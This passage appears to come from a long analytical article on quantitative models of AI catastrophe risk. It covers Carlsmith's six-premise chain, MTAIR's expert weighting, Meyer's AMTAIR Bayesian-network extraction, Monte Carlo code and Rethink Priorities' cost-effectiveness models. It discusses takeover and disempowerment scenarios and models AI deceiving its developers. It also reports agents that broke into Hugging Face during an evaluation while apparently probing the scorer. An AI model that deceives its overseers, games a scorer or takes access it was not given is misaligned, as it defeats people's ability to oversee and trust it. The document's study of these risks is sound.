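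The authors say they treat the models as competing "experts". On this reading, a weight expresses trust, as when someone listens to two advisers and settles on a figure between theirs. This is reasonable if the advisers have separate information, but here one person often supplies both opinions. If a user sets a low probability for timelines because earlier predictions about AI were too optimistic, and then enters a low outside credence for the same reason, the user has counted that reason twice.

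Considerations about reliability are especially awkward to handle in the model. A poor record for long-range forecasts is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it is a good reason to distrust a detailed forecast, so it should reduce the weight on the chain. The model instead prompts users to enter it as a credence, which treats unreliability as a sign that the risk is low, even though unreliable predictions can also underestimate the risk.

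Leaving out the outside view, however, doesn't stop readers from applying one. Anyone who privately discounts Carlsmith's 5% as too speculative has already combined the two, with weights that nobody else can examine. The model lets two people who disagree find out whether they differ about, for example, alignment or how far to trust this kind of argument. It also shows the result from the chain, the result from the outside views, and the combination separately, so a user who rejects the averaging can still use the other two. The combined figure deserves confidence only if the user has answered the right conditional question, and there is no record of similar forecasts to show whether a weight of 3 is better than a weight of 1.

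### A chain with three steps

Martin and colleagues wanted to compare several models with different structures, but they built only the one based on Carlsmith's six premises. Two of their proposals concern the framing of the whole argument. One is a companion model in which survival requires several successes. The other is a shorter chain:

1. Replace timelines and incentives with an estimate of when someone will develop AGI.
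2. Keep alignment difficulty.
3. Merge high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe into the chance of a takeover, given a misaligned system.

The model merges the last three premises because a takeover might happen in many ways, and a long list of requirements makes people more likely to overlook some of those ways. Merging the premises doesn't by itself change the result. Carlsmith's estimates become 52%, 40% and 24.7%, which still multiply to 5.1%. The result would change only if people gave different estimates when asked the new questions.

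Some informal evidence suggests that the answers would differ. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* checked the 5% with just two steps. The reader thought Carlsmith would accept at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035, and put the chance of catastrophe in that case at about 50%. Multiplying these already gives 5%, with 35 years left before the deadline. The reader's own estimate for the first step was 60%, which gives 30%. A commenter on the published reviews also merged the last three premises, saying that none of them seemed silly but separating them didn't help.

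A three-step model could also use Soares's answers almost as they are, whereas the six-input model can't use them. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for a premise similar to alignment difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe if misaligned systems are deployed. These multiply to about 77%, in line with his stated risk.

Its first step is less satisfactory because AGI and APS systems differ. Workshop participants noted that many forecasts define AGI by performance on a broad range of tasks, such as everything a person can do with less than a minute of thought. A system could meet that definition and still lack the abilities needed to outcompete humans strategically. Most published timelines concern AGI or economic transformation, so a forecaster who adopts one for the first step may be predicting the wrong event. Forecasters could make the same mistake with the six-premise chain, but asking directly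 about AGI would make the mistake part of the question.

### Criticisms of individual premises

The workshop's participants were fellows of PIBBSS, a research programme that brings scholars from other fields into AI safety. Several of them wanted to split alignment difficulty into two questions: how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems (premise 3a) and how hard it is to build aligned ones (premise 3b).

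Carlsmith's third premise requires aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones, so it leaves out a mixed world in which careful developers build aligned systems and reckless developers don't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers build attractive but misaligned systems, and an even chance in that case that aligned ones are much harder to build. The probability of both is 40%, which matches Carlsmith's original estimate. In another 40% of cases, misaligned systems exist alongside aligned ones, and the six-premise chain includes no risk from these cases. If they carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, compared with 24.7% where alignment is hard, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5.1% to 7.2%.

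The new question would therefore have to create a second branch. Multiplying it in as a seventh factor would leave out the mixed cases and might lower the total. Participants also wanted the model to show whether developers can detect misalignment, since this affects which systems they deploy.

Participants also thought the trillion-dollar threshold in the fourth premise was a poor fit for quiet or gradual takeovers, where there may be no trillion-dollar accident until humans have already lost control. The threshold better suits scenarios in which a system does visible damage, people respond, and the response fails. Levinstein had made a similar point in his review, where he asked for more attention to the possibility that humans hand over power voluntarily. The participants also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion dollars.

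Since Carlsmith meant the dollar figure only as a rough gauge, a generous reader can count a gradual takeover as satisfying the premise, but a literal reader will give such scenarios almost no probability. Removing the figure wouldn't be enough, because the seven-step version in the article omits it but refers to a large global catastrophe, which is no closer to a gradual transfer of power. An engineer might use a fault tree, a method from the nuclear industry that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes. It starts from the final failure and works back through AND and OR gates, so sudden, covert and gradual takeovers could each have their own sequence of steps leading to the same outcome. The workshop didn't propose a specific replacement.

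Participants agreed that "advanced capabilities" was also too vague, and suggested measuring skills such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which capabilities arrive could affect the risk, and a single slider for timelines can't represent that order. A system with strategic awareness but only modest skills might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would serve as a warning. A highly skilled system without much awareness or ability to plan might still take a single very dangerous step, such as designing and releasing a biological weapon.

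All of these changes remained suggestions. The published model has the distributions, the choice of reviewers, the outside credences and the weights, but it still uses Carlsmith's six premises. Equal weighting is the only workshop recommendation that a user can adopt without rebuilding the model.

### Whether weighted opinions make a model

Readers of the article also discussed whether it had produced a model. The economist Tyler Cowen had complained that, after about twenty years of debate, nobody had a mathematical model of how AI would destroy the world. One reader linked to a prediction market on whether Cowen would accept that such a model existed by October 2023.

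One commenter thought MTAIR plausibly qualified. It consists of causal steps, each conditional on the one before, and technical models could supply the inputs for some of them. The commenter compared estimating the later steps to estimating the chance of a war over Taiwan, where analysts run war games and consult experts because no equation for the decision exists.

Another reader replied that an economist would expect the model to represent the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves, and to work out how they would respond to one another. To an economist, the reader wrote, "models and survey results are different things". By that standard, MTAIR leaves the most important part to the people who set the sliders. When the model gives disempowerment a probability of 50%, that is because a reviewer, or the median reviewer in a group, thought the odds were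 even. The model doesn't represent how a government might detect a takeover or what a company would lose by shutting a system down.

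## Networks extracted from text and short probabilistic programs

The MTAIR team built its models by hand. In a 2025 master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer tried to use language models for most of that work. The resulting program, AMTAIR, converts a written argument about AI risk into a Bayesian network. Carlsmith's 2021 report was its main complex test case.

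It is hard to say how much time AMTAIR saves. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a background chapter of the thesis, estimates that each MTAIR model took 200 to 400 expert-hours, including consultation and revision. The only timed comparison, reported in the chapter *AMTAIR*, used a different paper on AI risk. Two people each took four to six hours to convert it, and the software took less than two minutes. The two people were only extracting an argument, while the MTAIR estimate also covers collecting experts' opinions.

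### From prose to a network

AMTAIR works in two stages. In the first, a language model (GPT-4 or Claude) lists the variables in a text's argument and the influences between them. It writes the result in ArgDown, a plain-text format for argument maps. An indented statement in ordinary ArgDown supports or opposes the one above it, but Meyer changed the format so that an indented statement is a cause of the one above.

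Suppose a text argues that AGI will improve itself rapidly, that this could produce systems that seek power, and that such systems threaten humanity. The model turns this argument into four lines, each indented further than the one above, with the threat to humanity at the top and the development of AGI at the bottom.

In the second stage, ordinary code reads the indentation and works out which probabilities the network needs. The language model supplies them, and the program stores them beside the variables in an extended format that Meyer calls BayesDown. The program then builds the network and draws it as an interactive diagram. Because the stages are separate, a person can correct the graph before any probabilities are added.

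Meyer first tried the method on a textbook example about wet grass, with these probabilities:

| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Any | 20% |
| Sprinkler on | Rain | 1% |
| Sprinkler on | No rain | 40% |
| Grass wet | Rain, sprinkler on | 99% |
| Grass wet | Rain, sprinkler off | 80% |
| Grass wet | No rain, sprinkler on | 90% |
| Grass wet | No rain, sprinkler off | 1% |

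These seven numbers determine every other probability in the network. For example, the sprinkler is on 32.2% of the time and the grass is wet 45.3% of the time. Someone who finds wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 35%. If they then see that the sprinkler is on, they should lower it to below 1%, because the sprinkler explains the wet grass and people rarely run it in the rain.

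AMTAIR sends the language model 18 questions about this network, although seven would be enough. The questions cover the overall probability of every event as well as the conditional probabilities, and the probability that each event doesn't happen. The extra answers can contradict the others, as they do in the published example, where the output gives 32.2% for wet grass and 44.8% for the sprinkler. These two values seem to have been swapped. Meyer considers the probabilities coherent partly because each pair adds up to 100%, but that check can't catch this kind of error.

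### Six premises become 23 nodes

For Carlsmith's report, AMTAIR produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows. Many of the additional nodes come from the discussion around the premises. They include deception by AI systems, efforts to correct failures, and mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that runs its own optimisation process. Misaligned power-seeking has several causes and several effects in the network.

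The node for deployment shows what the extra detail can add. Its probability depends on how strong the incentives are and whether the AI deceives its developers:

| Incentives | AI deceives developers | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

In the six-premise chain, a forecaster has to weigh deception informally when estimating the probability of high-impact failures, whereas in this model a reader can dispute the 75% figure alone.

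Most of the network's probabilities, however, are a language model's judgments rather than Carlsmith's. Even if every node has only two states, a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows needs at least 59 separate probabilities, and the chain supplies six. AMTAIR generated more than 100 questions. According to Meyer, the language model used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values for the rest. The published prompt for this stage contains an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities but doesn't mention the source document.

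Where probabilities are missing, Meyer assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no variable with no other information. He calls such estimates conservative, but 50% would be alarmingly high for some events in this network.

Some of the numbers also contradict each other. The published excerpt gives a 20.8% chance of human disempowerment, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. These imply a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, but his figure for disempowerment is 5.4%, the product of the first five. The language model seems to have assigned a correct number to the wrong node.

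The mistake is easy to miss in the diagram because the published drawing code labels each node with the overall probability written in the extracted text instead of calculating it from the tables. The catastrophe node therefore shows 5% whatever value the tables would give, so the match with Carlsmith's total is no evidence that the network reproduces his reasoning.

The thesis also gives two versions of the chain, one in the main text of *Context and Theoretical Foundations* and one in its footnotes. It states a total of about 5% for each.

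| Version | Six probabilities, in order | Actual product |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 5.1% |
| Main text of the thesis | 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50%, 65% | 6.4% |
| Footnotes of the thesis | 65%, 40%, 70%, 65%, 40%, 95% | 4.5% |

The footnotes omit the incentives premise and add one about deploying misaligned systems, with a probability of 70%. The main text changes the premises more, and starts with transformative AI "this century" instead of APS systems by 2070. Meyer attributes that version to the MTAIR team and notes that Carlsmith's estimates vary slightly between editions.

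Anyone who reuses the chain, including readers of Longterm Wiki's machine-written page on it, should therefore copy the premises from the 2021 report. The page is another example of reuse, but it isn't a reliable source for Carlsmith's figures.

### Two people as the benchmark

The accuracy of an extraction is hard to measure because there may be no single correct answer. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, points out that experts can disagree even about the basic structure of an argument. Meyer therefore asked two people with experience in formal logic and argument analysis, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, to make independent extractions. According to the *Preface*, they converted both Carlsmith's report and a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current and near-term AI might contribute to existential risk.

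Meyer describes high agreement on the core relationships in Carlsmith's report and says AMTAIR's probabilities fell within the range of expert interpretations. He doesn't report how many of the 23 nodes or 29 arrows matched, or how far apart the probabilities were.

The other paper's account is more specific, but it compares the two people with each other. They agreed almost perfectly on the core nodes, which included nuclear conflict, biological risks and environmental catastrophe. Their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decision-making. This is partly because a phrase such as "may intensify" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%.

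This supports extracting structure and probabilities separately, since people seem to find structure easier to extract. It provides little evidence of the software's accuracy. If the two people disagreed as widely about Carlsmith's report, falling within their range would be an easy test for the software to pass.

The thesis mentions 70% to 80% structural accuracy only as a level at which Meyer thinks the software could be useful. A summary of results describes what an assessment "would likely" find. The full test he proposes, which he leaves to future work, would involve five to ten experts working independently. It would count the changes needed to turn one graph into another, compare the probabilities, and check whether different extractions led to different policy conclusions. The "Red-Teaming Results" section of *Discussion* lists possible attacks, such as feeding the program circular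 or contradictory arguments, but reports no trials.

In Meyer's first attempt, the language model produced a plausible graph, but half the nodes were subtly wrong and several arrows pointed backwards. The probabilities bore no clear relation to the text, and repeated runs gave different structures. These problems led him to adopt the two-stage design. Runs still vary somewhat even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

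He also expects AMTAIR to have trouble with unstated assumptions, nested conditions, vague words such as "significant", and phrases such as "this approach" when the text has mentioned several approaches. For example, a writer might argue that current methods could achieve alignment but that commercial pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives, but not the connection between them.

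A Bayesian network can't contain loops, but Carlsmith's argument includes some. Accidents lead people to change how they build and use AI, which affects the chance of later accidents. To represent this, a modeller has to create separate nodes for successive periods, such as accidents in one decade and the response in the next. The published prompt includes an instruction for the language model to capture feedback loops without using cycles, but no explanation of how to do so.

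### Updating the chain on evidence

A working network could still be useful, because it can take in evidence that a simple product can't. In Carlsmith's chain, learning that premises 1 and 2 are true removes their factors from the multiplication. The risk rises from 5.1% to

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%.

A network that keeps all of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities must give the same result as his. But it can also represent why the earlier premises came true, which can affect how likely the later ones are.

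Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. The chance of APS systems by 2070 is 90% with fast progress and 40% with slow progress, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. Suppose also that the chance that alignment is difficult is 50% with fast progress and 17.5% with slow progress, which averages to 34%. Learning that APS systems are feasible (the first premise) raises the chance that progress was fast from 50% to 69%. This raises the chance that alignment is difficult (the third premise) from 34% to 40%, which is Carlsmith's figure.

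The risk rises from 9.9% to about 12% if people also learn that progress was fast, and falls to about 4% if they learn that it was slow. Someone using the original chain would have to notice this connection and change the alignment estimate by hand.

Evidence can also have opposing effects. Suppose that premises 1 and 2 are true, and that developers' tests catch systems seeking power 60% of the time if alignment is difficult and 20% of the time if it isn't. Catching one raises the chance that alignment is difficult from 40% to 67%. But the warning might prompt governments and companies to prepare, so that the chance of disempowerment after a high-impact failure is 25% with a warning and 62.5% without one, which still averages to Carlsmith's 40%.

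| Effect of a warning | Risk if tests catch power-seeking | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the estimate of alignment difficulty | 16.5% | 6.2% |
| Also leads people to prepare | 10.3% | 9.6% |

The same warning greatly raises the estimated risk of disempowerment in the first row but barely changes it in the second. The rows differ only by an arrow from warnings to disempowerment, so missing one relationship during extraction can cause large errors in how new evidence changes the estimate.

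In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. Such agents make the first premise more likely, and their commercial value supports the second, although completing long tasks doesn't by itself demonstrate the strategic awareness that APS systems require. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The intrusion is relevant to the fourth premise because the agents gained access that nobody intended them to have, but it doesn't satisfy the premise, since it happened during a test and caused far less than $1 trillion in damage.

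A network can also represent the difference between observing something and causing it. In the wet-grass example, finding the sprinkler on lowers the chance of rain from 20% to 0.6%, because people rarely use it in the rain. Turning it on yourself doesn't change the chance of rain, which stays at 20%. Similarly, a company that chooses to withhold a system may have found a problem with it, but if a law requires every company to withhold its systems, the delay isn't evidence about any of them.

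Meyer illustrates this use with a rule that developers must certify a system as safe before deploying it. He assumes the rule cuts the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and says the total risk would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. If every route to catastrophe goes through deployment, the risk falls in proportion, to between 0.7% and 1.4%, so the result follows mostly from the assumption about how well certification works. A network would be more informative if it included side effects, such as developers moving to countries without the rule.

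### Short programs

Small, runnable versions of the chain are rare apart from Carlsmith's sampling in Guesstimate and Bates's spreadsheet. Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with distributions, would suit the task well, but no one seems to have published a version of the six premises in it.

The simplest Python version draws each premise's probability uniformly from between 10% and 90%, which gives a mean risk of 1.6% and a median of about 0.7%. The program uses no evidence about the premises, so it would give the same result for any other argument with the same six-step structure.

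Francesca Gomez's Monte Carlo project has a different structure. Gomez, who had worked on risk in financial services, built it for a course on AI safety to estimate the chance of losing control of a deployed AI model. The program gives the model a score *D* for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself, and a score *R* for protective measures. Each score is a weighted sum of randomly drawn values. The program then converts the difference between them into a probability:

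risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*D* − *R* − *T*))).

*T* is the threshold at which the risk begins to climb steeply, and *k* controls how steeply it climbs. Gomez based the capability ranges on Google DeepMind's evaluations of its Gemini 1.0 models. She chose the weights and the values for protective measures herself.

With capabilities at that level, the median risk over 10,000 rounds was about 1 in 60 million. In a second scenario with much stronger capabilities and the same protection, the median was 14.5%, with results ranging from 1.2% to 81%. The model has no premises about incentives, timelines or human disempowerment, so it isn't a version of Carlsmith's chain. It addresses a narrower question that a developer might ask before a release.

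Its very small probabilities depend heavily on *k*, which no data on loss of control can yet determine. Halving *k* would replace the odds with their square root, changing 1 in 60 million to about 1 in 7,800 and 14.5% to about 29%. The direction of the change between the two scenarios is more credible than either probability.

A very short program can keep Carlsmith's premises and add second-order uncertainty. The following version, written in Python with the NumPy library, draws each premise's probability from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes but only produces values between 0 and 1.

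```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)   # fixed seed, so each run repeats the same draws
n = 100_000                      # number of simulated sets of six probabilities
c = 10                           # a larger c means less spread around each mean

# Carlsmith's 2021 estimates for premises 1 to 6
mean = np.array((0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40, 0.95))

# One row per set and one column per premise; each column keeps its mean
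p = rng.beta(mean * c, (1 - mean) * c, size=(n, 6))
risk = p.prod(axis=1)            # multiply the six values in each row

print("Mean:", risk.mean())
print("Median:", np.median(risk))
print("Middle 90%:", np.quantile(risk, (0.05, 0.95)))

# Mean risk after learning that premises 1 and 2 are true
p1, p2, *rest = p.T
print("Given 1 and 2:", risk.mean() / (p1 * p2).mean())
```

The mean is about 5.1%, as in the original calculation, and the median is about 4.3%. The middle 90% of results run from about 1% to 12%. The value *c* = 10 is only illustrative. It gives the two 40% premises a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and a user with survey data could choose a different spread for each premise.

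The last line gives 9.9%, the same as removing the first two factors, because the program draws the premises independently. The program would also work with correlated draws, and then learning that premises 1 and 2 are true would change the probabilities of the later premises as well. In the earlier example of six premises at either 90% or 30%, learning that the first two are true raises the mean risk from 4.7% to 13% if the premises vary independently. If they are all high or all low together, it raises the mean from 26.6% to 59%, because two true premises make it much more likely that all six are at 90%.

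## Cost-effectiveness models that compare AI risk with other causes

A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs to know the probability of an AI catastrophe, how much a given sum would lower it, and how much good the same money would do if spent on nets. The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), which Rethink Priorities launched in November 2023, makes this kind of comparison for projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

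The CCM does not take its AI risk from Carlsmith's argument, although both multiply probabilities. Its documentation contains none of the six premises and does not link to the 2021 report. The CCM multiplies the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the effect. The risk of extinction is an input that users can set.

A user could enter Carlsmith's 5.1% in the CCM, which comes to about 0.11% a year if spread evenly from 2023 to 2070. But the CCM would use only the total, so it still would not model the six premises separately.

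The team came closest to discussing the premises when a reader objected that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of reducing AI risk. It replied that alignment might be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or so easy that the money would make no difference, and that persuading people to adopt a solution would also be difficult. These points bear on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, but in the CCM they only help justify a single number.

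### From dollars to years of life

The CCM reports its results in DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For existential risk projects, the model counts additional years of human life. As Rethink Priorities describes it, the calculation has four main steps:

1. The user sets the project's cost, its chances of success and failure, and how much a success would lower the yearly risk. Inputs can be distributions, and the CCM draws 150,000 sets of values from them.
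2. For each set, the program determines at random whether the project works, backfires or does nothing, and whether a disaster happens.
3. A project that makes no difference to the outcome scores zero. One that prevents extinction scores all the years of life that people go on to have before a cutoff date, and one that causes extinction loses them. Smaller catastrophes count as well.
4. The program averages the scores and compares the average with the cost.

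The model assumes that a project affects the risk for a few decades at most, so its value comes from helping humanity survive that period.

One of the ready-made projects is an "AI Misalignment Megaproject". Users' notes on the model list these default inputs:

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Cost | $8 billion to $28 billion |
| Chance of no effect | 97.3% |
| Chance that an effect is good | 70% |
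| Chance that an effect is bad | 30% |
| Size of a bad effect | 30% of a good one |

On average, the megaproject therefore achieves

2.7% × (70% − 30% × 30%) ≈ 1.6%

of what a guaranteed success would achieve.

One reader calculated that the megaproject would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. Another pointed out that this calculation treated every effect as good and left out the possibility of backfiring. Correcting both errors, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the figure to roughly 0.3%.

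Rethink Priorities does not consider these defaults forecasts and told users to put very little trust in them. It had planned to publish fairly authoritative numbers, but the team couldn't agree on them. A reader noticed, for example, that under these defaults the megaproject was more likely to fail than a small AI project. The team accepted the reader's reasoning and expected to change some of the templates.

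### Scores that depend on attitudes to risk

The users' notes also record results for several projects. The table's second column gives the ordinary average, and the third shows how much the score changes under various degrees and kinds of risk aversion. GiveWell is a charity evaluator, and its "bar" is the cost-effectiveness it looks for when recommending grants.

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Range across attitudes to risk |
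|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |
| GiveWell's bar | 21 | 16 to 21 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | −10 to 73 |
| Portfolio of projects against biological risks | 132 | 0 to 132 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 |
| Chicken welfare campaign | 719 | 221 to 717 |

The AI project has some effect in 2.7% of the simulations but changes the outcome in fewer than 0.4%, because usually no disaster was coming or the disaster happens anyway. Almost all the project's value comes from a few extreme results. Counting only the middle 99.9% of results lowers its score from 154 to 27, and counting only the middle 99% lowers it to zero.

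Some of the risk-averse weightings penalise spending that achieves nothing and penalise harm even more. With the default inputs, good effects contribute 70 units of benefit for every 9 units of harm from bad ones. A simple penalty on harm would therefore turn the total negative only if harm counted nearly eight times as much as an equal benefit. Weightings that also discount very unlikely successes can produce a negative score with a smaller penalty on harm, because the project's benefits are so improbable.

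Laura Duffy of the CCM team set the levels of risk aversion partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, since no measurement determines how risk-averse a donor should be. The poll offered a choice between saving 10 lives for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the gamble only if the chance was above 5%, where it saves 50 lives on average. Duffy used that threshold as the cutoff for moderate risk aversion.

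### The length and size of the future

By default, the CCM stops counting in the year 3023 and limits the population to what the Earth can support. The team was divided over the date and settled on it as a compromise. Users can move it much further out, and the model then has people settling other star systems at a constant speed in every direction. The settled region is a growing sphere, so the number of systems in it rises with the cube of time. If each system has the same population, the total years of life lived by time *T* at expansion speed *v* are proportional to

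*v*³ × *T*⁴.

Doubling the speed of expansion multiplies the total by 8, and doubling the time before extinction multiplies it by 16, while doubling the population of each system only doubles it. Rethink Priorities likewise found that the time before extinction and the speed of expansion had the largest effects on the value of these projects.

A long future also makes the average unstable. One reader supposed that a project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A run of 150,000 simulations would then include only 1.5 such successes on average, and about 22% of runs would include none. In other runs, the largest result would be a backfire. Rethink Priorities found that the average for a long future swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

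The model assumes that all its inputs are independent, and running more simulations doesn't fix this. The team warns that the expected value of projects might be massively negative if they were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity could colonise space quickly.

Extending the time horizon also makes the comparison between causes less even, because the CCM counts benefits over centuries for existential risk projects but takes the cost-effectiveness of health charities as given, without modelling their long-term effects. The team told one reader that it had tried to capture the kind of value people traditionally associate with each cause, and that adding side effects would make the results depend heavily on which ones it chose.

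Saving a life today may also affect how many people live later, and omitting this effect from a model could change which cause appears more cost-effective. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard models of population growth to challenge the view that preventing extinction should be the top priority for anyone who values present and future generations equally.

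### Extinction is only part of existential risk

Another reader suspected that the CCM confused existential risk with extinction risk. The team replied that the model distinguishes extinction from smaller catastrophes but doesn't include other outcomes as bad as extinction. A later commenter pointed out that the tool's text describes a successful project as lowering "existential" risk, but divides the future into eras that each have a yearly probability of "extinction".

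This makes it harder to use Carlsmith's estimate in the CCM. His last two premises concern permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. If half the catastrophes in his 5.1% left people alive, a user should enter only 2.6% as the risk of extinction, and the CCM's estimate would leave out the benefit of preventing the other half. Extinction also might not be an existential catastrophe. One commenter argued that humans could eventually die out but leave behind AI systems or other descendants who continued to create value.

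The CCM also leaves out lasting benefits from permanent changes to humanity's course. For example, a project that helped create an aligned superintelligence might reduce every later risk. The team suggested that users who expect such a system could set the risk very low after the next century and treat the project as slightly raising the chance of reaching that low-risk period.

### A successor that divides up a total

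In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them using a newer model. The model compares existing charitable funds instead of invented projects and has no six-premise chain. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the probability of extinction from AI as a share of a total that modellers must split among AI, biological and nuclear risks.

How the total risk is split between AI and biology matters a great deal. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 60% of it from AI and 25% from biology. The AI risk is then 6% and the biological risk 2.5%, so AI is 2.4 times as risky. If the shares are instead 50% and 35%, the risks are 5% and 3.5%, and AI is about 1.4 times as risky. For this reason, Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among these funds than in the rest of its recommendations.

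Carlsmith's chain could provide only a single number for AI's share, as with the CCM. The newer model also needs separate estimates of how much particular projects can reduce each risk, and Rethink Priorities calls these uncertain too.

It treats the future in more varied ways than the CCM does. It estimates each fund's effects in six periods, the last beginning 500 years from now, and scores them under 14 worldviews with different moral and factual assumptions. Five of these worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, exclude effects more than 100 years away. For the other worldviews, the calculation largely assumes that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous time and that the risk will fall if humanity survives it. Duffy acknowledges that the risk might instead stay level or rise and fall repeatedly.

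The model also discounts the cost-effectiveness of funds outside AI by 40%, because advanced AI could make their work less useful. A team member chose this figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. Raising the discount to 90% gives AI funds little extra money. The higher discount doesn't make AI projects more likely to succeed, so they remain unattractive under the more risk-averse worldviews.

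### What lowering each premise achieves

The six-premise chain can still be useful in a cost-effectiveness model if the modeller knows which premise a project changes. Let *R* be the product of the six probabilities and *pᵢ* the probability of premise *i*. If the other five stay the same, the change in *R* for each unit of change in *pᵢ* is

*R* / *pᵢ*.

With Carlsmith's original estimates, cutting alignment difficulty from 40% to 39% lowers the 5.14% risk by one fortieth, or about 0.13 percentage points. Cutting the last premise from 95% to 94% lowers it by only 0.05 points. The table compares these one-point cuts with two other ways of defining an equal change, with all reductions in percentage points.

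| Premise | Estimate | Reduction in risk if the premise falls by 1 point | If it falls by a tenth of its value | If its odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 0.08 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.93 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 0.08 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.13 | 0.51 | 1.93 |
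| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The middle column of results shows no difference between the premises, although the first and last columns seem to favour work on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so cutting any of them by the same proportion has the same effect on the risk. Lowering alignment difficulty from 40% to 36% reduces the risk to 4.6%, and so does lowering the last premise from 95% to 85.5%.

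The six-premise chain can't rank projects without information about what they cost and how much they change the probability of each premise. Carlsmith's estimates don't show whether lowering the probability of the alignment difficulty premise by one percentage point costs more or less than doing the same for the disempowerment premise. Bates's comparison of safe and dangerous worlds doesn't show this either, because Bates was looking for the premise that would be most informative to learn about.

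People who disagree about the premises will also disagree about the value of the same change. Lowering the probability that alignment is difficult by one percentage point reduces the risk by 0.58 percentage points with Kokotajlo's answers, but by less than 0.03 with Garfinkel's.

Progress on one premise makes progress on the others less valuable. Halving the probability that alignment is difficult lowers Carlsmith's 5.1% risk estimate by about 2.6 points. Halving the probability of disempowerment as well lowers it by only another 1.3 points. A funder therefore needs to consider what other funders are likely to achieve.

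Two features of the chain can also make a project look better than it is:

- The premises are conditional. A law that keeps the most cautious developers from deploying their systems could lower the fourth premise but raise the fifth, because the systems that remain in use would belong to less careful groups.
- The deadline is 2070. A project that delays APS systems from 2065 to 2075 lowers the first premise, and the chain counts the whole reduction as safety even if the same catastrophe happens a few years later.

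### Adding a price

Suppose a project costs *C* and lowers one premise by a fraction *f* of its value, and that a catastrophe would destroy *L* years of life. The expected benefit for each dollar is then

*R* × *f* × *L* / *C*.

A comparison of two AI projects depends only on *f* / *C*, because *R* and *L* are the same for both and cancel out. The risk estimate is useful for comparing AI with other causes, because *R* and *L* no longer cancel.

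As an illustration, take a $1 billion programme of alignment research that has a 20% chance of making any difference. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it lowers alignment difficulty by two percentage points and a 20% chance that it raises it by 0.6 points. The average change is a reduction of

20% × (80% × 2 − 20% × 0.6) ≈ 0.3 points.

This lowers Carlsmith's total by about 0.04 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, and they would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, 320 billion years of life would be lost. The programme then saves about 120 years of life per $1,000, nearly six times GiveWell's bar in the table above.

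Other plausible inputs can change the result greatly. If the effects on alignment difficulty were a tenth as large, the figure would be 12, well below the bar, and nobody can measure whether a research programme has changed the probability of this premise by 0.3 points or 0.03. Counting a steady population of 8 billion over the next thousand years, and ignoring other threats to it, would multiply the result by 25. Replacing Carlsmith's 5.1% with his later estimate of above 10% would only about double it.

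Such estimates also go out of date. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel observed that AI changes faster than most areas of global health. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may become much less effective after an election. An estimate of *f* therefore stays useful for less time than an estimate for malaria nets.

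*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* puts the alignment research community's chance of averting disaster at 10% in cases where AI would be misaligned by default, a condition similar to Carlsmith's third premise. It then divides this chance by the number of researchers to estimate the value of one career.

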